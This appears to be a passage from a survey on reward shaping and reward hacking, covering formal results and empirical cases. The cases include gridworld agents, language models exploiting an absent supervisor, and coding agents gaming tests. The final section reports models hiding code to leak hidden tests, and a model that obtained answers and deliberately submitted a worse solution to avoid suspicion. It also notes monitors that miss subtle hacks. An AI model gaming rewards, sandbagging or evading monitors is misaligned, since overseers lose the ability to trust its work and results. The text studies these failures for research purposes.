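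Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the ordinary reward can rely only on shaping of this form, apart from rescaling the rewards. But as Bahrpeyma explains, other bonuses can be safe in particular environments, and researchers have since found wider classes of bonuses that are safe under extra assumptions.

The potential can change during training, as long as the shaping reward subtracts the potential the old state had when the agent was there and adds the new state's current potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potentials while the agent learns. However, many learning systems store past experience and reuse it. If such a system updates the potential of only one of the two states in a stored step, the terms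 no longer cancel.

### What shaping does to learning

The theorem is about which policies are best, but an agent still has to find one of them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

The ideal potential would be V*, the value function of the best policy. In a world where actions always work, the shaped reward is then 0 for the best action and negative for any other, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew V* wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng, Harada and Russell set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight moves from the goal has a potential of −10.

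Even using V* as the potential may not be enough for an agent to learn a task. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the values that the agent assigned to actions before trying them. With a starting value of 0, the agent learned quickly, although its behaviour took a while to settle down. With starting values of 1 or −1, it did not learn the task within 100,000 training steps. When the values start at 1, every action turns out worse than the agent expected, so it has to try them all. When they start at −1, it can settle for the first mediocre action it finds.

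They also show that a potential can penalize small improvements. At γ = 0.9, moving from a state with potential 9 to one with potential 9.5 earns 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45. The potential would have to rise by more than 1 for the reward to be positive. The agent recovers the difference later, but at first it may learn to avoid the step.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how much the choice of potential matters. Besides the faulty bonus, they tested two potentials on their grid crossings, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest walkable path. On the grid with lava and a seven-by-seven view, agents reached the goal in 93% of final tests with the path distance, 76% with no shaping and 61% with the straight-line distance. The path distance guides the agent to the gap in the lava, whereas the straight-line distance can lead it into the lava. The straight-line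 potential had no clear effect on learning speed because results varied widely from run to run.

Both potentials made the agent fall into lava more often early in training. They run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and because falling into lava ends the task, lava must also have a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12 with the straight-line potential. Over a whole episode, falling into lava and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent that has hardly explored responds only to the large immediate reward. In the first 500,000 steps, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the path distance and 53.3% with the straight-line distance. For a physical robot, these extra falls could be a reason to avoid a potential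 that is harmless in theory.

Shaping also made some agents fail at an easier task. On the grid with a wall instead of lava and a five-by-five view, all ten runs without shaping learned to reach the goal, but three of the ten runs shaped with the path distance never did. The agents in those three runs looped until time ran out. Because the potentials are negative, an agent gets a small positive reward at each step even when it stands still, and the looping episodes collected more undiscounted reward than the successful ones. This seemed to explain the failures, so the researchers shifted the potentials so that standing still gave a negative reward. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

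Shaping preserves any mistake in the ordinary reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) rewarded a cleaning agent according to a sensor that couldn't tell removed dirt from dirt under a rug, and used potential-based shaping to guide the agent to the dirt. The trained agent covered two patches of dirt with rugs and took nothing to the bin.

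## How wrong can a reward be before optimising it does harm?

Most specified rewards differ from the intended objective somewhere, and many of the differences never matter. The office robot's mail penalty did no harm until letters could go missing. To find out which differences matter, we can compare the specified reward with a second reward function, the *true reward*, which expresses the intended objective exactly, even if nobody can write it down. We then ask what happens to an agent's return under the true reward when it raises its return under the specified one.

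### A strict test

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards, they are hackable when the agent's possible policies include a π and a π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

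If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the specified return can never lower the true one.

Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are each worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the reward leaves out a third of the job but is still unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the specified reward and lower on the true one. If the designer rewards only the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the specified reward and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true values are 1 and 2.

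Rough numbers can be safe too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though together they are worth only 2.5. Leaving things out tends to be safe if the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing the reward includes.

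### Why chance removes the safe cases

So far the robot has made a fixed choice of rooms. Now it can act at random, and the reward is again for the attic and bedroom only. One robot cleans the kitchen every day. Another cleans the whole house on one day in six, chosen at random, and does nothing on the other days.

| Policy | Specified reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen every day | 0 | 1 |
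| Whole house one day in six | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The two rewards now rank the policies in opposite orders, so a reward that was unhackable has become hackable.

The one-in-six figure comes from a general argument. Suppose two unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst policy, and an agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the return under each reward rises steadily from its lowest value to its highest. Any other policy therefore has the same return as the mixture with λ = α under the first reward and the mixture with λ = β under the second. For cleaning the kitchen, α is 1/3 under the true reward and β is 0 under the specified one. Whenever α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them (here λ = 1/6) is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. Unhackable rewards must therefore have α = β for every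 policy, so they rank all policies identically.

The only exception is a *trivial* reward, which gives every policy the same return and so gives the agent nothing to optimise.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents that randomise separately in each state instead of tossing one coin at the start. The result holds for any set of policies that contains some policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the specified reward, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the result, because both sets still meet this condition.

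This leaves very few safe substitutes for the true reward. A designer can multiply it by a positive number or add potential-based shaping, since neither changes the ranking. But a reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning a house, can't safely replace a reward for everything the owner cares about.

### Finite lists of policies, and a correction

The result is different if the agent chooses from a finite list, such as all the policies that take one fixed action in each state. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has a nontrivial, unhackable substitute that ranks the policies differently from the original. The proof gradually changes the reward until two policies tie, which must happen before their order can reverse. A reward that turns a strict preference into a tie is still unhackable.

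*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem needs another condition. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line, a reward can only keep their order, reverse it or make them all tie, so the substitute described in the theorem doesn't exist. This is always true of a list of two policies, because any two points lie on a line. The corrected theorem excludes these cases, which the paper rightly calls a minor change.

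Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that a safe substitute exists, not that the designer's reward is one. Agents that learn by trial and error also usually act partly at random, so their policies don't come from such a list.

### What the test does not measure

The test compares pairs of policies but ignores how much worse one is than the other. Suppose cleaning any of the three rooms is worth 1, but the designer rewards the kitchen with 1.01. Cleaning only the kitchen then earns 1.01 and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom on one day in 200 earns 1.005 and has a true value of 1.005. The specified reward favours the worse policy, so the rewards are hackable. Yet no change of policy that raises the specified return can lower the true return by more than 0.01, and the policy with the highest specified return cleans the whole house.

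The test also treats the two rewards alike, so it counts policies that are excellent under the true reward and poor under the specified one. Skalse and colleagues note that such policies are a smaller worry because an agent is unlikely to find them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is not expected to solve climate change. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses, or weight each pair of policies by how likely training is to reach it. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but a hackable reward may still work well.

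### When leaving something out does damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much damage an incomplete reward can do. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are too limited to increase them all at once. The reward counts only some of these attributes.

For example, let the true value be √x + √y, where x and y are non-negative and total at most 10. The reward counts only x, and the agent starts at x = y = 2.

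| x (specified reward) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the agent uses spare resources, so x grows without reducing y and the true value rises. Once the total reaches 10, each further unit of x has to come out of y, which is scarcer and worth more, so the true value falls. A designer who stopped testing at (8, 2) would have seen the true value rise throughout.

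The agent still ends up above its starting value of 2.83, so in this example optimising the incomplete reward is better than doing nothing. If it had started at (5, 5), where the true value is 4.47, every step would have done harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in some state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. The damage therefore depends on how low that value is. Suppose x and y can go below zero, and the true value is their sum, except that units below zero count double. The agent again starts at (2, 2), with a value of 4. If y can't fall below −3, the agent finishes at (13, −3), with a value of 13 − 6 = 7, which is an improvement. If y can fall to −30, the agent finishes at (40, −30), with a value of 40 − 60 = −20, and lowering the limit on y further makes the result worse without bound.

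If units below zero counted only once, trading y for x would keep the total at 10 and do no harm. By the main theorem, every incomplete reward leads to unlimited damage, given a low enough floor, if and only if, for any level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded region. Roughly, this condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The condition holds, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less extra value for the resources it uses.

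Their main illustration is a system that recommends content. The true value adds up advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the last two start out high. Whichever two attributes the reward counted, the true value eventually fell below its starting level. These results were calculated from an invented formula, so they show how the damage could happen but don't measure how much real recommenders have caused.

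There are two possible remedies in this model. One is to make the agent leave y alone, in which case it would stop at (8, 2), with a true value of 4.24. But the agent would need to know what the designer forgot to mention. The other is to keep updating the reward. At (8, 2), an extra unit of y is worth more than an extra unit of x, so the designer could switch the reward to y and stop the agent at (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can guarantee improvement if the designer always rewards whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resources, and if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. If the agent may waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. The agent must also not interfere with the updates.

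### When the agent's model is wrong

A planning agent can make the wrong choice even with a perfect reward, because its predictions may be wrong. Suppose the office robot's model gives a short route a 95% chance of delivering the coffee and a long route 90%. The floor on the short route is often wet, so its real chance is 60%. The robot takes the short route, although the long one has the higher expected reward under the correct probabilities.

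*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure by analogy with hacking. Two transition models are *exploitable* if one policy is better than another under the first model and worse under the second. Any two models are exploitable over the same rich sets of policies as before, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them makes all policies equally good.

The earlier proof doesn't work here because the return is a weighted sum of rewards but depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way. The new proof considers small changes to a policy. If any such change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the planner can be misled. If no such change exists at any policy, the paper shows that the two models must agree about every pair of policies. The argument also works for two reward functions, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues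 is a special case.

Every case of exploitation has a counterpart in hacking, because some second reward function reverses the order of the same two policies under the real transition probabilities. But some cases of hacking have no counterpart in exploitation. Suppose one reward function gives reward for pressing a left button and another for pressing a right one, whatever the state. These reward functions are hackable, but no error in the transition probabilities could change the return from always pressing the same button.

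The paper finds that the guarantee of a safe substitute does not extend to finite lists of policies. Its counterexample has three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order. This case is harmless, because no modelling error could mislead the planner, but it rules out a general guarantee.

### The safe horizon

Since some disagreement is almost unavoidable, the paper also asks when it stays small. It calls two models *ε-exploitable* if they rank two policies in opposite orders and each does so by a margin of more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any state and action, measured as the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. With rewards between 0 and 1, the *safe horizon* is

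H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than H, the models are not ε-exploitable under any set of policies.

Suppose the office robot's model gives each move a 0.9 chance of success, but the real chance is 0.85 and the model is otherwise correct, so δ = 0.05. Office rewards run from −9 to 0, so after rescaling, ε = 1 is a margin of 9 points, the difference between one step in the worst state and one step in the best. The safe horizon is (2 + √80)/2, or about 5.5 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.82. An error of 0.01 would give a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 would give 101. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ).

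These figures overstate the problem, because a fixed margin matters less when returns are larger. The highest possible return is 10 at an effective horizon of 10 steps and 100 at a horizon of 100. If the designer tolerates a margin of one tenth of the maximum at each horizon, the allowed error falls from about 0.012 to 0.0011, a factor of 11. With the margin fixed at 1, it falls by a factor of about 120.

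The formula describes the worst case, which the paper constructs by swapping the effects of two actions. Ordinary errors may do much less harm. Designers can reduce model error by collecting more data about how the office works, but that data wouldn't correct a faulty reward. Lowering the discount factor is another way to stay within the safe horizon, but as the choice between options A and B showed, it can change the agent's task.

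### Treating the reward as evidence

One response to misspecification is to have the agent take the reward less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer expects a robot to cross dirt and grass, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a shortcut across one square of lava takes four steps, and the route around it takes eight. A robot that assumes lava adds 0 to the reward takes the shortcut, because its total reward is −4 and the longer route's is −8.

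The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the written reward and w* the true one,

P(w | w*) is proportional to exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that w produces in training),

where β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the probable true ones. The training environment had no lava, so true rewards that differ only in their value for lava explain the written reward equally well, and the agent remains uncertain about lava.

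The agent then has to plan cautiously. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so an agent that plans using the average would still take the shortcut. If it judges each route by its worst case instead, the shortcut is worth −14 and the way round −8, so it avoids the lava.

In simulated grids, robots that reasoned like this entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They did so even without a lava detector, when they received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The cautious robots faced a harder inference, finding weighted sums of the 50 numbers that would explain behaviour planned from the labels. In another test, two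 sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

The method's main assumption, restated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. The bicycle's reward did not meet this assumption, because it produced circling in training. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes a good approximation of the true one. In the experiments, the possible rewards were all weighted sums of features, and the designer's errors were assumed to follow a simple pattern with no systematic bias.

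Caution also makes the robot miss opportunities, since it avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. How cautious it is depends on details the designer has to choose. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes taking the worst case for each state or for the whole course of events, or comparing rewards with some baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of baseline changed the results. For example, if the baseline is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

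### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a policy that works tolerably well already exists, the designer can penalise the agent for moving too far from it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that designers choose a reward because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked a motorway slip road, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

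They therefore require the specified and true rewards to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the specified reward has a lower true return than the trusted policy. Unlike the strict test, this definition sets a threshold for harm, which is the trusted policy's true return.

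They also prove a lower bound on the improvement. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of the reward concerned under the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [specified gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations. If the trusted policy divides its time equally between two situations and the new policy spends 80% of its time in one of them, χ² is 0.36. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends 0.1%, χ² is about 9.8. There is no guarantee for a policy that visits a situation the trusted policy never visits.

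Suppose χ² is 0.36 and the specified gain is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175. With a correlation of 0.4, the bound is −0.125, so the new policy might be worse than the trusted one.

Developers of language models often use a similar penalty that compares the probabilities of the policies' actions instead of the situations the policies reach. This penalty can stay small even when small changes in the actions add up to a large change in the outcome. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the action probabilities but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

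Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on visits in five environments. The table gives median true returns (higher is better). The language model's "true" reward comes from a larger model that scores its answers.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Specified reward alone | With penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
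| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented harm in all five environments. In traffic and glucose control, it also produced most of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the pandemic simulation it produced only about a tenth. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do.

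Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found another weakness in the method. It uses a neural network to estimate how far the agent has strayed from the trusted policy, and too little training of this network let some agents visit states that the trusted policy never visits. More training reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also trained agents to do well under the worst of all the true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the specified one. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, this raises the guaranteed minimum true gain from 0.175 to 0.20. Their agents had better worst-case returns and competitive returns under the actual true reward.

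The designer still has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen one, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Repairing the reward

The designer can also try to correct the reward itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and pair examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy. A person chooses the better example in each pair. They then update the correction to fit these choices.

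A user who compares the robot that kept messing up the lab to collect a tidying reward with one that leaves the lab tidy will choose the second. That choice doesn't show whether the first robot's reward is too high or the second's is too low. The method initially favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high somewhere. It also avoids changing rewards for pairs of behaviours that the written reward already ranks correctly. Both tendencies weaken over time, so the method can still correct a reward that is too low.

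Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once another round leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. By the strict test, the repaired and true rewards are then unhackable over just two policies, the trained one and the reference. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair without error, that they judge each course of events by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, and that the repaired reward agrees with every choice they make.

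The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose control and tomato tasks. In all four, the repaired reward produced a policy better than the reference, and the final results matched or beat those of every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising distance from the reference policy. Even a reference policy with random settings was good enough for the comparisons.

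A program, rather than people, made the choices in these tests. It based them on the true reward, with some random errors, so the results don't show how well the method works when users are consistently mistaken. When the researchers trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in glucose control.

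## What have agents done when the reward did not match the intent?

In practice, designers seldom have a true reward to compare with the specified one. Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using small simulated worlds in which the researchers know both rewards. They train the agent on the specified reward and score it on the true one.

The cleaning agent Osei trained, which hid dirt under rugs, comes from such a study. Its world is a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can cover a patch with a rug, or vacuum it up and carry it to the bin, one load at a time. The specified reward depends on how many squares a sensor registers as clean. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin.

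Before training an agent, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered the dirt ended with a sensor score of 24.0 and no deliveries. The policy that carried dirt to the bin ended with 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads on average. Cheating therefore barely raises the final score, but it is much easier to discover, because covering a patch takes one action and delivering it takes a long sequence. Covering is also quicker, since an agent with a full load has to visit the bin before it can vacuum up the next patch. After 500 training episodes on the sensor's reward, the agent reached a score of 23 and delivered nothing.

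### Penalising the known cheats

Osei's remedy comes from research on constrained MDPs, which include the earlier problem of limiting spills, but it uses a fixed penalty instead of a strict limit. The training reward falls by 2 whenever the agent covers dirt, and by another 2 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Covering a patch adds 1 to the sensor's count, so the agent now loses 1 overall. An agent trained this way for 800 episodes covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads, again with a sensor score of 23.

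The cost measures the gap between the two rewards exactly. If a patch no longer registers as dirt at the end of an episode, the agent has delivered it, covered it or kept it on board, so

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost.

If a designer enforces a limit of K on the cost, the number of deliveries can fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K. But a designer who can measure this cost could have rewarded deliveries in the first place, because subtracting the cost once from the sensor's gain gives the number of deliveries, which is the true reward.

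The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the system gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the agent trained without a penalty. Osei trained and tested both agents on a single layout. The paper also says the penalised agent abandoned no dirt, but reports that it had a cost of 1 without covering anything, which means it finished with dirt on board.

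### A bad reward or too little exploration?

An agent may do something unwanted because its reward is badly specified or because it fails to maximize a good reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how to tell these cases apart. It describes a teaching tool in which students edit the rewards of a small grid world and watch an agent learn. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10, while each earlier step carries a penalty of 0.1. A pit four steps from the start also ends the episode, normally with a penalty of 10, but students can change that penalty to a reward.

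If the pit is worth R and the discount factor is 0.95, the two routes return

- goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.60 ≈ 6.38;
- pit: 0.95³ × R − 0.29 ≈ 0.857R − 0.29.

The pit is a better destination than the goal if its reward, R, is above 7.774. Jueng trained ten agents with the pit worth 5 and ten with it worth 20, for 600 episodes each, and by the end all twenty went to a pit. That is the best policy when the pit is worth 20, and it returns 16.86. When the pit is worth 5, it returns only about 4.0, so those agents did badly even by the reward they were given. They didn't learn how much the goal was worth because the pit was close and ended the episode. Jueng at first mistook this failure for reward hacking.

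When the pit is worth 20, the designer has to change the reward, because more training will only confirm the agent's choice. When it is worth 5, better exploration should help, but Jueng doesn't report a longer run, so the experiment doesn't show whether more training alone would be enough. The comparison also requires knowing the best policy, which Jueng calculated by value iteration, and nobody can do that calculation for an agent that writes software.

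### Language models in small worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small tasks from 2017. In some of these tasks, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wants. They used four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model made several attempts from the same starting point, and training reinforced the attempts that scored better than the rest of the group. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both the observed reward and the hidden score, so any large gap between them came from training.

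In the Absent Supervisor task, a shortcut crosses a penalty square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Training had improved both, but the shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is absent, so more training on that reward can't be expected to close the gap.

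In Island Navigation, the observed reward and the hidden score are the same, and an agent that reaches the goal earns about 45. Most of the trained models instead walked into the water, which ended the episode and stopped the penalty of 1 per step, much as the hole did in the earlier maze. Reaching the goal was worth far more than ending the episode early, but the models mistook the water for the goal and seldom found the real one, though one run of the 14-billion-parameter model did.

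Boat Race rewards the agent for entering arrow squares in the right direction, to encourage it to complete laps. The two larger models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, and ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, and estimate that an agent could earn about 50. But they inferred that figure from the original tasks and limited their own episodes to 50 steps. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed nearly perfect laps without training on the task and earned only 24. Stepping back and forth therefore seems to earn almost as much as completing laps, so an agent that found both strategies would have little reason to prefer laps.

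| Task | What the trained agents did | Was this the best policy under the written reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Pit worth 5 | Went to a pit | No, the goal was worth more |
| Pit worth 20 | Went to a pit | Yes |
| Island Navigation | Mostly walked into the water | No, the goal was worth more |
| Boat Race | Stepped back and forth over one arrow | Nearly as good as laps |
| Absent Supervisor | Took the shortcut | Yes, when the supervisor was absent |

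Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training. They gave credit for single steps as well as whole attempts, told the model to consider unexplored areas, and let it see its last ten steps instead of two. The instruction to explore delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for randomness didn't change the failures, and a larger one made the model's output incoherent. These results are unsurprising in Absent Supervisor, where the reward favours the shortcut. The result for Island Navigation is more informative, because an agent that explored well there would have received much more reward.

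The researchers also tested larger models without training them. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13, which they count as gaming the specification. But the prompts left out the rules, and the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so this looks more like a result of missing information than exploitation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well by accident on a task about accepting shutdown, because it treated the square that shuts it down as an item to collect. In Boat Race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so part of its original failure came from not being told the task.

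### Flawed rewards and loose environments

Small worlds show how a failure comes about, but their designers create the gap between reward and intent on purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases that surprised the researchers involved, 16 of them newly reported by the people who saw them. Some are successes, such as an unconventional winning move in Go. The paper sorts the failures in simulators and games into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the designer has to change what it counts. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment allows something the designer never intended, so the designer has to fix the environment.

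In a well-known example, researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward because they assumed it reflected finishing the race. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

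A reward for damaging enemies in the strategy game StarCraft II failed similarly. Some enemy units have shields that recharge, so instead of destroying those units, the agents let the shields recharge and then shot at them again. This is the same flaw as rewarding the office robot each time the lab becomes tidy, except that here the enemy undoes the work.

In a third case, people supplied the reward. They watched short videos of a robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

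In a game of hide-and-seek, the flaw was in the environment. The reward was for finding or avoiding the other team, which is the aim of the game. But the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them over the walls of the hiders' shelters. In another StarCraft experiment, agents ran out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle competently, and the agents collected the reward.

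In the case closest to planning, researchers trained an agent to play Doom entirely inside a neural network that had learned to predict the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, or put out their fireballs as they formed. These moves got a high score in the model but would have failed in the real game. The reward for survival was fine, but the agent exploited errors in the predictions, as in the earlier theory of exploitable models.

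Dharna and colleagues say that the boundary between reward problems and environment problems is fuzzy. The researchers fixed the StarCraft failure by changing what happened at the edge of the controlled area, so it counts as an environment problem. If they had penalised the agents for leaving, it would count as a reward problem. A task in the dungeon game NetHack is just as hard to classify. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down, and a program checked whether the Oracle was next to the agent. One agent stayed on the first level and ate a mold that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random. When one looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. The agent passed 40% of the time, and earlier methods hadn't found the trick, perhaps because they explored less well. The program tested whether the agent had reached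 a goal, so stating a task as a goal condition doesn't remove this kind of failure.

These cases show that such failures occur in many fields and often surprise experts. We can't estimate from them how common the failures are, because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases, and nobody counted the experiments in which the agent did what the designer wanted.

### Coding agents and their tests

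For the most capable language models, much of the evidence comes from programming. Developers train these models partly by rewarding them for writing code that passes a set of tests. A model can pass by solving the problem, but it may also be able to pass by skipping difficult tests, finding the expected answers or looking up what the grading program checks.

The evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers still report it in their documentation for recent models, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved. Some incidents, including break-ins during evaluations, have affected systems outside the test.

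*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes several examples. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

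Such reports are better evidence about current systems than grid worlds are, but they include only the cheating that somebody detected. A higher rate may mean that a model cheats more, that it hides its cheating less well or that the evaluator looked harder. A model that lowers its own score to avoid suspicion, as in the Claude case, could escape a check for only implausibly good results.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run without safety training. On tests designed to reveal a focus on the grader, the models reasoned about it in 30–32% of runs and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. In at least 7% of runs, a model took such actions without mentioning the grader in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not have caught every case. The tests offered a grader to exploit, so these figures don't measure how often a released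 model does this in ordinary work.

Penalising the hacks is harder here than in the cleaning grid, where the program could always detect when the agent had covered dirt. Developers have to rely on automated monitors that make mistakes. If a monitor catches crude hacks and misses subtle ones, a penalty makes the subtle ones relatively more rewarding. Hu and colleagues therefore let the model learn from detected hacks, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters that they remove after training. In their experiments, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

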